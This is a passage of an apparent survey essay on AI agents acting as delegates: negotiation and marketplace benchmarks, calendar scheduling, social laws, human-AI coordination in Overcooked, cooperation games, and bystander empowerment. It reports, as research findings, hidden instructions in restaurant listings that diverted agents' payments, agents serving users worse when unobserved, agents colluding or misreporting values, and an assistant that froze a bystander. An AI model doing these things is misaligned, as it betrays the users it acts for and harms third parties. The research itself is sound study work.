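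Other studies conflict on whether a better model wins a better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Qwen model got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found the opposite for buyers in a simulated supply chain. GPT-4o-mini earned the buyer an expected profit of $2,782, even after allowing for the 15% of its negotiations that failed and the 12% that ended in irrational deals. The much stronger GPT-5.2 earned the buyer $2,059 and tended to reach more balanced agreements. Such agreements may be good for the two sides together, but a buyer who expects a loyal delegate might object.

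A finished deal is therefore weak evidence of loyalty, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) also concludes. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared eight models' negotiations with and without the user present. In five of seven games, the user's average payout was higher when the user was present, with no clear difference in the other two. This is worrying because delegates are most useful when their users are absent.

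*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger market in which every person and business was simulated. In the bigger version, 100 customers each wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as tacos and live music, and 300 restaurants offered them. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked the restaurants' agents about menus and prices, and paid for an order. An order was worth twice the average price of the dishes if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers.

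More choice made the results worse. When an ordinary search returned 100 restaurants instead of 3, the customers' total fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they found. They also chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, so a restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Instructions hidden in a restaurant's description often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to that restaurant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick.

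These results show that the choice of model can greatly affect what customers get. But Bansal and colleagues compared markets run with different models and, unlike Project Deal, didn't test whether a customer with a strong agent gains at the expense of one with a weak agent. Newer models may have overcome some of these faults.

### Scheduling without sharing calendars

In most office scheduling, agents mainly need information from each other, and no money is involved. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents a private calendar with 16 time slots. The agents had to arrange five meetings, one after another, each with three participants. They could send messages and move existing commitments, though moving some carried a larger penalty than moving others. A meeting counted only if all its participants entered it in the same slot and earlier meetings stayed consistent.

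The table shows the results for five of the seven models when costs varied. Excess cost is the cost of moving commitments minus the cost an ideal planner with full information would have incurred. Unfairness measures how far an agent's excess cost was from the average in its group. Leakage measures how much the other agents learned about a calendar. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns.

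| Model | Meetings arranged | Excess cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little, but the costs in its groups were high and unevenly shared. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, compared with 29.2% for the other models. If Ana's delegate doesn't say that moving her hospital appointment would be difficult, the others may ask her to move it. The instructions barred agents from sharing their full costs but let them describe a change as difficult, so a delegate could have protected its user without revealing much. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest leakage and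 the fairest results, which suggests that a delegate can often keep information private and still tell the others what matters. None of the agents revealed the private reasons for their users' commitments.

Zou and colleagues also tested simple programs under the same conditions. In one test, each participant's program sent all its costs to the organiser's program, which picked the lowest-cost slot. These programs arranged every meeting, with an excess cost of 0.32 and two messages per meeting. A program that revealed nothing by the study's measure arranged only 48.9% of meetings. Zou and colleagues assume honest reports in both tests and throughout the rest of CalBench. Agents that exaggerated their users' costs to avoid moving anything would make the trade-off harder.

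### Speaking for a person in a group

Some group decisions depend on opinions instead of costs or prices. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained other models to write each person's criticism from that person's opinion and the draft.

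Researchers judged a representative by its effect on the group's decision. By this standard, its criticism can be worded differently from the person's own if people would be equally happy with the final statement. When trained representatives replaced members of the group, even all of them, predicted agreement with the statement fell little or not at all. It fell significantly when untrained models were used instead.

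An average can hide a poor representative. One participant supported a tax on wealth but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The output of the larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, included the same concern, while that of the smaller one, with 1 billion, only expressed agreement with the draft. Replacing one person is also a weak test, because the model that wrote the statements tended to ignore unusual criticisms. The study also used a model to predict how much people would agree with the results instead of asking them. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations that help design decision procedures, and don't recommend them as substitutes for people accountable for a decision.

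### Delegates as commitments

Bargains often fail because people change their minds, so it might help to have a delegate that can't. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this in a game for six people. Each player started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everybody kept what they had left; otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

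When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five ready-made programs to play instead, 13 of 15 groups did, and when people set a program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that choosing a program in advance helps people keep to a plan despite the temptation to contribute less and anger at others who do. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size with so few groups, and the people who played for themselves had taken part in an earlier experiment. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier account of the same experiment, found that most people who used a program would rather play for themselves next time.

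A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of loss if they missed it. People who used programs contributed in more rounds, but their groups ended up with more unequal amounts. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of groups without programs reached the target, significantly more than groups with programs. When they could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

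The programs seem to have carried out their users' intentions too rigidly. When there were three possible contributions, their groups put an average of 92 units into the fund in the first game, well above the target of 80. After the users revised the rules, the average in a second game was just under 80, and many groups narrowly missed or overshot the target. A person who sees the fund at 76 can add the last 4 units. Language models could talk to each other and make such corrections, but this flexibility would also let them abandon their plans.

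### Unequal agents, collusion and large groups

Project Deal suggests that people with weaker agents may lose money without knowing it, so we can't rely on them to complain or switch agents. Kapoor and colleagues want the public to have access to capable models and computing power that the large platforms don't own. This would narrow the gap between agents but not the gap in wealth. If Ben and Chi had no money, they couldn't buy Ana's place however skilled their delegates were. Krier would therefore settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving everyone an equal vote. He also expects poorer people to bargain together. For example, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution.

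The same ability makes collusion easier. If Ben's and Chi's delegates secretly agreed to claim that each job was worth 5, Ana would get about 9.3 from the deal instead of 11. Greater loyalty wouldn't prevent this, because both delegates would be serving their users well. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language-model agents colluded. Krier proposes making offers public and having programs search them for signs of corruption. That would help expose a false claim but would also reveal some of what delegates are supposed to keep private.

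A single user can also exploit the need for everyone's consent. Ana could demand 14 of the 15 units that the other jobs are worth, and with hundreds of people involved, one refusal could block a deal. Krier suggests that each neighbour enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine these prices into one offer. Anyone who asks for too much risks ending the deal. He would also tax people on the prices they claim, so that an absurd claim is expensive to maintain.

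Negotiation becomes harder as the number of delegates grows. Three delegates form 3 pairs, 20 form 190 and 1,000 form almost half a million. Deals that need several parties at once, like the one on the shared computer, are even harder, because 20 delegates can form more than a million groups. Imas and Krishnan tested language-model agents that each owned one item and wanted another. Swaps worked well with a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Adding a central planner or letting the agents issue IOUs helped only a little. When Imas and Krishnan added money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got the item it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

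Defenders of delegates can therefore answer that agents needn't negotiate in pairs. They can trade through an exchange, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know why people made their offers or decide whose interests count most. But somebody has to build the exchange, set its rules and make sure that people pay, and Imas and Krishnan found that the agents didn't invent money. An exchange also works best for things that people can buy separately. Ana will give up her place only if Ben and Chi both pay, so a market for the computer would have to accept joint bids, and finding the best combination of those bids is the planning problem again.

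## The view that conventions can replace models of people

An exchange for computer time would still have to collect bids and search for the best combination, but drivers on a two-way road don't have to do either. They all follow the same rule about which side to drive on, so cars going in opposite directions pass safely even though no driver knows where the others are going or why. The rule works between strangers who can't talk to each other, and nobody has to reveal anything private.

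AI agents could also rely on conventions. If everyone in an office keeps to the right of the corridor, a delivery robot can pass Dee without working out whether she wants to go to the kitchen or the printer. Agents that share enough rules of this kind would need few explicit models of people, because they could use the rules to predict what others will do without knowing what they want.

Some conventions are also self-enforcing. If everyone else keeps right, a driver who keeps left will crash, so nobody gains by breaking the rule. Keeping left would work equally well if everyone did it, so agents need a way to settle on the same rule. Designers can give them the rule in advance, or the agents can learn it in training.

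### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) developed the idea of giving agents rules in advance. One of its examples was a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, with different members of the department programming different robots. Nobody could program them all, and if the robots had to negotiate or call a central controller whenever their paths crossed, they might have little time for anything else.

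A social law is a set of restrictions on what agents may do in particular situations. Every programmer obeys it and can count on the others to do so. The restrictions must leave agents enough freedom to do their work. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent robots from colliding but also stop them from working. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it leaves every agent able to get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

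They illustrate the trade-off with robots on a square grid. One law makes every robot follow the same winding route through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. A better law creates a network of one-way main roads. Alternate rows run left and right, alternate columns run up and down, and the first robot to reach a junction has priority. Robots leave the main roads only near their destinations, where stricter rules apply. On a large grid with few robots, a trip whose distance equals the grid's width takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The robots still choose their own destinations and routes, but they must be able to detect others on neighbouring squares.

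### Why finding a law is hard

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle, which is to make each variable in a list true or false so that every condition in another list holds. A condition might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". In the matching design problem, an agent has to pass through a row of gates, one for each condition. It can pass the gate for the example condition by taking the action "x", "y" or "not z", but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. A law that lets the agent through every gate therefore gives a solution to the puzzle. With 20 variables, there are more than a million ways to forbid one action from each pair of opposites.

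Designers need to search for a law only once, as long as the agents and their environment stay the same. If a computer takes 1,000 hours to find a law and agents then use it for a million decisions, the search averages 3.6 seconds per decision. Finding a law is also easier than finding the best joint plan for agents with partial observations, which is NEXP-complete. It takes polynomial time if an agent's state consists of a few separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

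*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) shows that finding the least restrictive law that works is NP-hard, even if the agents act only once. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently, so designers may settle for a law that works but forbids more than it needs to.

### Planning as if alone

The early work assumed that each agent had a fixed goal and that laws held without chance playing a part. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents that collect rewards and whose actions have uncertain results. Each agent plans as if the others followed a default policy, such as standing still, so at each step it considers only its own actions rather than every combination of the agents' actions.

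Planning this way is dangerous without a law, because two cars that each assume the other is parked may collide. Fernandez and colleagues therefore measure how well a law protects agents from this mistake. Let E be the reward an agent would expect if the others followed the default policy. A law has a robustness of α if every agent gets at least α × E when all of them plan alone and obey the law. Finding α requires solving one single-agent problem for each agent, which takes much less computation than solving the whole game.

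In one of their examples, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each wants to reach the other's corner. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision. If a law allows them to move only clockwise, they never collide, and each gets its full reward.

Stricter laws can be safer but allow smaller rewards. Suppose a 10 mph speed limit has a robustness of 0.95 and allows a car to expect a reward of 4, while a 30 mph limit has a robustness of 0.7 and allows 8. The car is guaranteed 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 under the lower limit and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 under the higher one. A slower vehicle might do better under the lower limit. Fernandez and colleagues leave the choice between such laws to lawmakers, so the method doesn't settle whose interests count.

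### Smallest jobs first

On the shared computer, designers could adopt the rule "smallest jobs first". Ben's and Chi's jobs are shorter than Ana's, so they run, and the users get the best possible total of 15. The rule uses only running times, so nobody asks what any job is worth, and Ana gains nothing by claiming that hers is worth 16.

The rule gives the best plan here because the two smaller jobs happen to be worth more together than Ana's. If Ana's job were worth 20, running it alone would be best, and the rule's plan would be worth 5 less. Suppose her job is worth 20 one day in ten and 9 on the other days. A perfect planner then averages (9 × 15 + 20)/10 = 15.5 a day, and the rule averages 15. The rule is therefore better if finding out everyone's values reduces the planner's average by more than 0.5 a day.

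Ana has reason to object, since she never gets the computer while Ben and Chi have jobs to run. She may also be able to get around the rule by splitting her job into two parts of 3 units each. Both parts would then go first, the remaining 4 units would be too few for anyone else, and the total would fall to 9.

Dee still loses 7 when two jobs run. Designers could protect her with a second rule that allows only one job a day, and no agent would need to know that she exists. But Ben's or Chi's job would then run instead of Ana's, for a total of 8 or 7 instead of 9. The designers would also have to know that noise bothers people next door, and the agents wouldn't notice if Dee moved to another office. Conventions therefore shift much of the work of understanding people from the agents to the designers, who do it in advance for everybody.

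Ana's delegate has a reason to break the "smallest jobs first" convention, because it would gain 9 by starting her job before the others. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents obey social laws. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else keeps. In *Stable Social Laws* (1998), Tennenholtz accepted that some laws may be irrational to follow if the agents have different designers. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists why self-interested agents would comply as one of the field's basic questions. A program that controls the computer's queue could enforce the order, but many shared environments have no such controller.

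### Putting the rule in the prompt

Designers can give a language model a convention in ordinary words. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests how well this works on a classic computing problem. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they deadlock, because each holds one fork and waits for another.

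In each run, five copies of one model acted at the same time without communicating. Deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the deadlocks to symmetry, since identical agents in identical positions have no reason to choose differently. They then changed the instructions or the communication for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

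| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to vary the timing at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |

Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. Neighbours then often compete for the same first fork, and the loser has none, so the philosophers can't deadlock with one fork each. This rule took one paragraph to state and produced the most meals. Three rounds of messages also prevented deadlock but needed four to five times as many calls to the model.

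Thinking about the others prevented deadlock nearly as well as the rule did. The difference between 0% and 5% is one run in 20, which could easily be chance. The agents also ate more often with the rule, which is stronger evidence in its favour. However, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried these changes only on the model that had failed most, and a stronger model might gain less from a rule.

### Learning a convention

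Agents can also learn a convention that nobody wrote, through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at the same time. Suppose two robots each get a reward of 1 whenever they pass in a corridor without colliding. If both happen to keep right slightly more often than left, keeping right earns slightly more reward, so each does it more often, until both always do. If they had started out keeping left slightly more often, they would have learned to keep left.

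Each robot's best policy can change during training because its partner is learning too. If the partner keeps right 70% of the time, a robot that always keeps right passes safely 70% of the time. If the partner's next update reduces that to 40%, the same policy succeeds only 40% of the time. The robot's earlier experience is now misleading, although the corridor has not changed. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) describes a common way to make learning more stable. During training, the learning program uses information from all the agents, but each finished agent acts only on its own observations.

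A shared reward also makes it hard to work out whose actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. If three cooks deliver a soup and each receives 20 points, the one who blocked the doorway gets as much encouragement as the one who did the cooking. Sheng and Paleja say this problem gets harder as teams grow and tasks get longer. Their method gives an agent a bonus if its action makes a teammate more likely to follow up with an important step soon afterwards. For example, if putting an onion on the counter raises that probability from 20% to 50%, the bonus reflects the 30-percentage-point increase. When they instead rewarded agents for handing things over, some agents passed objects back and forth without getting any more cooking done.

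Even when training succeeds, the agents may learn habits that strangers don't share. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites agents that trained together on Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner could play the newest card, a code they both understood but no human partner would have guessed.

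### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues argued that agents need to learn about people before they can work with them. They pointed out that a mistake by an opponent usually helps an agent, while a mistake by a partner hurts it. In their competitive example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that expects 8 points gets 1 if its partner makes a mistake. An agent trained against copies of itself can therefore beat people but work badly with them.

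They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they used 12 to 17 recordings of people playing together to train programs that imitated human players. They then trained a new agent with one of these programs as its partner. Sixty people each played with only one type of agent, either this one, one trained alongside copies of itself, or one trained in a population of other learning agents.

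Teams with the agent trained on a human model scored significantly higher overall, leading in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The other agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen, an agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, such agents expected everyone to walk round in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

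Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitation program behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so it might have prepared its partner for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that training an agent with varied partners could largely replace the use of a model of people. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself and from a different random start, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before, halfway through and after training, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

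In a test with 114 people, each participant played 20 one-minute games with agents of every type. Teams with the new agent delivered the most soups, and participants preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with an imitation of people. The new agent's performance depended on having trained with unskilled partners. With a simulated person, its team made 10.6 deliveries on average, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

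The result shows that agents can learn to work with people in this game without a human model. The human model that Strouse and colleagues used for comparison was crude, based on half of just five recordings for each kitchen, so the result doesn't show that human models are useless. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that human models worked better in Minecraft when they combined imitation with planning.

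Strouse and colleagues' method also relied on every player wanting the same soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who preferred to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The agent had trained with artificial partners that differed in habits and skill but not in their preferences.

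### More kitchens, more people

Later work has tried to cover more of the ways people behave. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on several deliberately varied conventions and tested it and three other agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only agent whose teams outperformed people paired with an expert human. Its human partners' behaviour clearly matched a known convention at 2,349 of 5,000 moments (47%), so the known conventions accounted for much of what people did but still left out a lot.

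Strouse and colleagues warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) addresses this by using a generative model to produce partners, and reports a test with 40 people in two of the more demanding kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) considers variety in kitchens as well as partners. In its study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent and rated whether each agent adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them.

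Those ratings matter because a team's score doesn't show who did the work. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the agent left most of the hard work to its simulated human partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) therefore examines how much people and their AI partners depend on each other's actions.

Almost all of these experiments paired one person with one agent. A second person has their own habits, and the two people may also develop a way of working together that the agent has to fit into. Sheng and Paleja recorded 30 participants in 90 games, each played by two people and one agent. As far as they know, theirs is the first such study in Overcooked.

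Their method first trains a varied pool of teams and gives each a quality score from 0 to 1. A second program then learns to recognise which of these teams the current game most resembles. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to a good team with a score of 0.9 and a 70% chance to a poor one with a score of 0.2. The estimated quality of play is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the agent's next few actions change the chances to 60% and 40%, the estimate rises to 0.62, and the agent receives a bonus based on the increase of 0.21. This trains the agent to steer its partners towards patterns that have worked before.

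Sheng and Paleja report that, in groups of two and three, teams using this method performed better than teams using methods that relied on variety alone. This suggests that variety becomes less sufficient as groups grow, though 30 people is a small sample. Steering can also work against people whose preferences differ from the score. For example, if a cook wants to make tomato soup, the agent could still steer the whole kitchen towards onions.

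### When breaking the rule pays

The cooks in Overcooked all gain when the team does well. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, even though everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Refusing to cooperate earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so players gain by breaking a convention of cooperating, whereas drivers don't gain by breaking a convention of driving on the right.

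Melting Pot tests agents in situations like this and in purely cooperative ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios, which seem to call for trust, forgiveness and reciprocity, but also stubbornness and deception. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the environment but must deal with unfamiliar individuals, usually alongside familiar ones. This tests whether the habits a group has learned still work when outsiders join.

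In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could develop a convention by talking. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they all fish at once and then discuss the results, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. If each takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80 in the first month, falls to 20 and recovers to 40 in the second, and runs out in the third.

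Most of the 15 models used up the resource in every run. The best model, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 53% of runs. That fell to 33% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined an established group, though with only 15 runs in each condition, the fall could be due to chance. Preventing discussion increased overuse by 22% among the four best models.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a principle from moral philosophy, "what if everybody does that?" They told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. But the message also gave the agents the exact limit, so the arithmetic may have helped as much as the moral principle. The models they tested are more than two years old, so their failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

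CoopEval offers a more recent comparison. Tewolde and colleagues told six models, mostly from 2025, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Without any further arrangement, all but the oldest almost always refused to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways to make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If each stops cooperating for good once the other has refused, cooperating earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Refusing from the start earns 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.
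- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did before.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them. It could cooperate if both players use it and refuse if only one does, so a player who stays out expects 1 point instead of 2.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments in advance. If anyone who refuses to cooperate must pay the other player 2, refusing while the other cooperates earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2.

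The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff when everyone does. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Payoff in a mixed group | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
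| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, though everyone refusing to cooperate is also stable. The differences in the table therefore reflect how the models used the arrangements. Contracts and mediation did best, but both need somebody to enforce the agreement. Repetition needs no enforcer, so it is the best evidence here that agents can sustain a convention by themselves, but it depends on the same agents meeting again.

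Reputation did worst, although it should suit interactions between strangers. With it, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues examined the models' stated reasons and found mostly self-interest and almost never a wish to follow a social norm. This is unsurprising because the instructions told the models to maximise their own points. Designers who want agents to follow conventions for reasons other than self-interest would have to write different instructions or train the agents differently.

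None of these tests measures what happens to users. They score fish, meals, soups or points, and the agents in GovSim, DPBench and CoopEval don't represent anyone. A high score could be bad for people outside the game. In one of CoopEval's dilemmas, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. They get the full score for cooperation if both name $5, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If the players were acting for two shops, customers would pay less when cooperation failed.

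## Whether an agent may count only its own user's interests

The shops' customers are bystanders when agents set the prices in that pricing game. Dee is also a bystander, because she loses 7 when two jobs run on the shared computer. People disagree about whether the delegates are at fault for ignoring her.

One view is that an agent should count only its user's interests. Ana can trust her delegate with her medical records because she knows it acts only for her. If it might give up her place whenever it judged that somebody else needed the computer more, she would have to watch it and would have a reason to tell it less. Dee can turn to the law or get a delegate of her own, and Ana's delegate may protect Dee poorly because it knows little about her.

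The opposing view is that these protections often come too late. Dee may never find out why her office is noisy, and no law can cover every meeting room booking, but the delegate is present whenever it is about to cause harm.

Agents could also take a position in between, either counting bystanders' losses at a reduced weight or refusing to seriously harm a bystander, whatever the benefit to users. These two rules can lead to different choices. If the delegates plan together and count Dee at half weight, they still run Ben's and Chi's jobs. If no bystander may lose more than 5, they have to run Ana's job alone, however much Ben and Chi would gain.

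### Measuring what a bystander loses

Every rule that protects bystanders needs some measure of what they lose, but an agent usually doesn't know their goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues use empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions influence which future states occur. It is the mutual information between the person's actions over the next few steps and the state that follows, or how much someone who saw only that state could learn about what the person did.

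Suppose Dee stands in a hallway with four doors to four rooms and is equally likely to try each.

| Situation | Rooms Dee may end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| All four doors open | 4 | 2 bits |
| A robot has left boxes in front of two doors | 2 | 1.5 bits |
| Boxes block all four doors | 0 | 0 bits |
| A random door opens, whichever one she tries | 4 | 0 bits |

In the last case Dee can still end up in any room, but she has no say in which. A measure based only on which rooms she can reach would not detect this problem.

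Empowerment was originally defined as the maximum mutual information over all the ways a person might choose actions. Yang and colleagues drop the maximum and call the result "effective empowerment". It would be 0 for somebody who always goes to the same room, even with every door open, if it were calculated from what people actually do. Their experiments avoid this problem by using simulated moves. For each first move a person could make, a program runs many three-step simulations, in which everyone moves at random apart from that first move, and records where the person ends up.

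An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant in the same environment. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least a set amount, compared with the reference assistant, and lowers the bystander's by at least another set amount. The bystander is disempowered if it loses more from the assistant's extra trade-off actions than it gains from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, if the assistant takes 10 more trade-off actions than the reference and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 5 bits. If the assistant's other behaviour adds at most 3 bits, the bystander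 ends up at least 2 bits worse off.

This is close to an accounting exercise, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose trade-off actions. But it shows that the problem lies in the assistant's policy. A narrow corridor lets an assistant block a bystander, but the bystander is worse off only if the assistant does so.

### Four hundred small grids

To find out how often assistants do this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments on a 5-by-5 grid. A user and a bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square, which then moves elsewhere. Walls and boxes get in their way. An assistant, trained by reinforcement learning to help only the user, can move the boxes.

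The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. At the lowest, the assistant has a body on the grid and can only push boxes next to it. At the next, it can also pull them. At the third, it has no body and can move any box at any time. At the highest, it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

The researchers trained assistants with two different objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal. The other, which they call goal inference, was to get the user to the goal, though the assistant didn't have to infer that goal because its observations included it. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

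| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could do little. The differences aren't statistically significant in the first two rows, but they are highly significant in the last two. Both assistants faced the same layouts, so the objective caused these differences. Greater capability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help its user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

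The assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the bystander's movements acted as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing removed the noise. The other assistant had little reason to do this. It calculated the user's empowerment from simulations in which the bystander always moved at random, so freezing the bystander didn't improve the score.

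If this explanation is right, consideration for the bystander played no part in the second assistant's restraint. A more accurate prediction of where the bystander would be might have made freezing attractive again. The result also suggests that an agent that learns more about its user, but nothing about other people, can become more dangerous to those people.

Bystanders lost influence in other ways too. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the game. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third case, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

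Whether the third case counts as harm depends on the baseline. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so an assistant that leaves the box alone looks harmful by comparison. But the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all. Someone who thinks a loyal agent must avoid harming strangers but needn't rescue them would object to counting this as harm.

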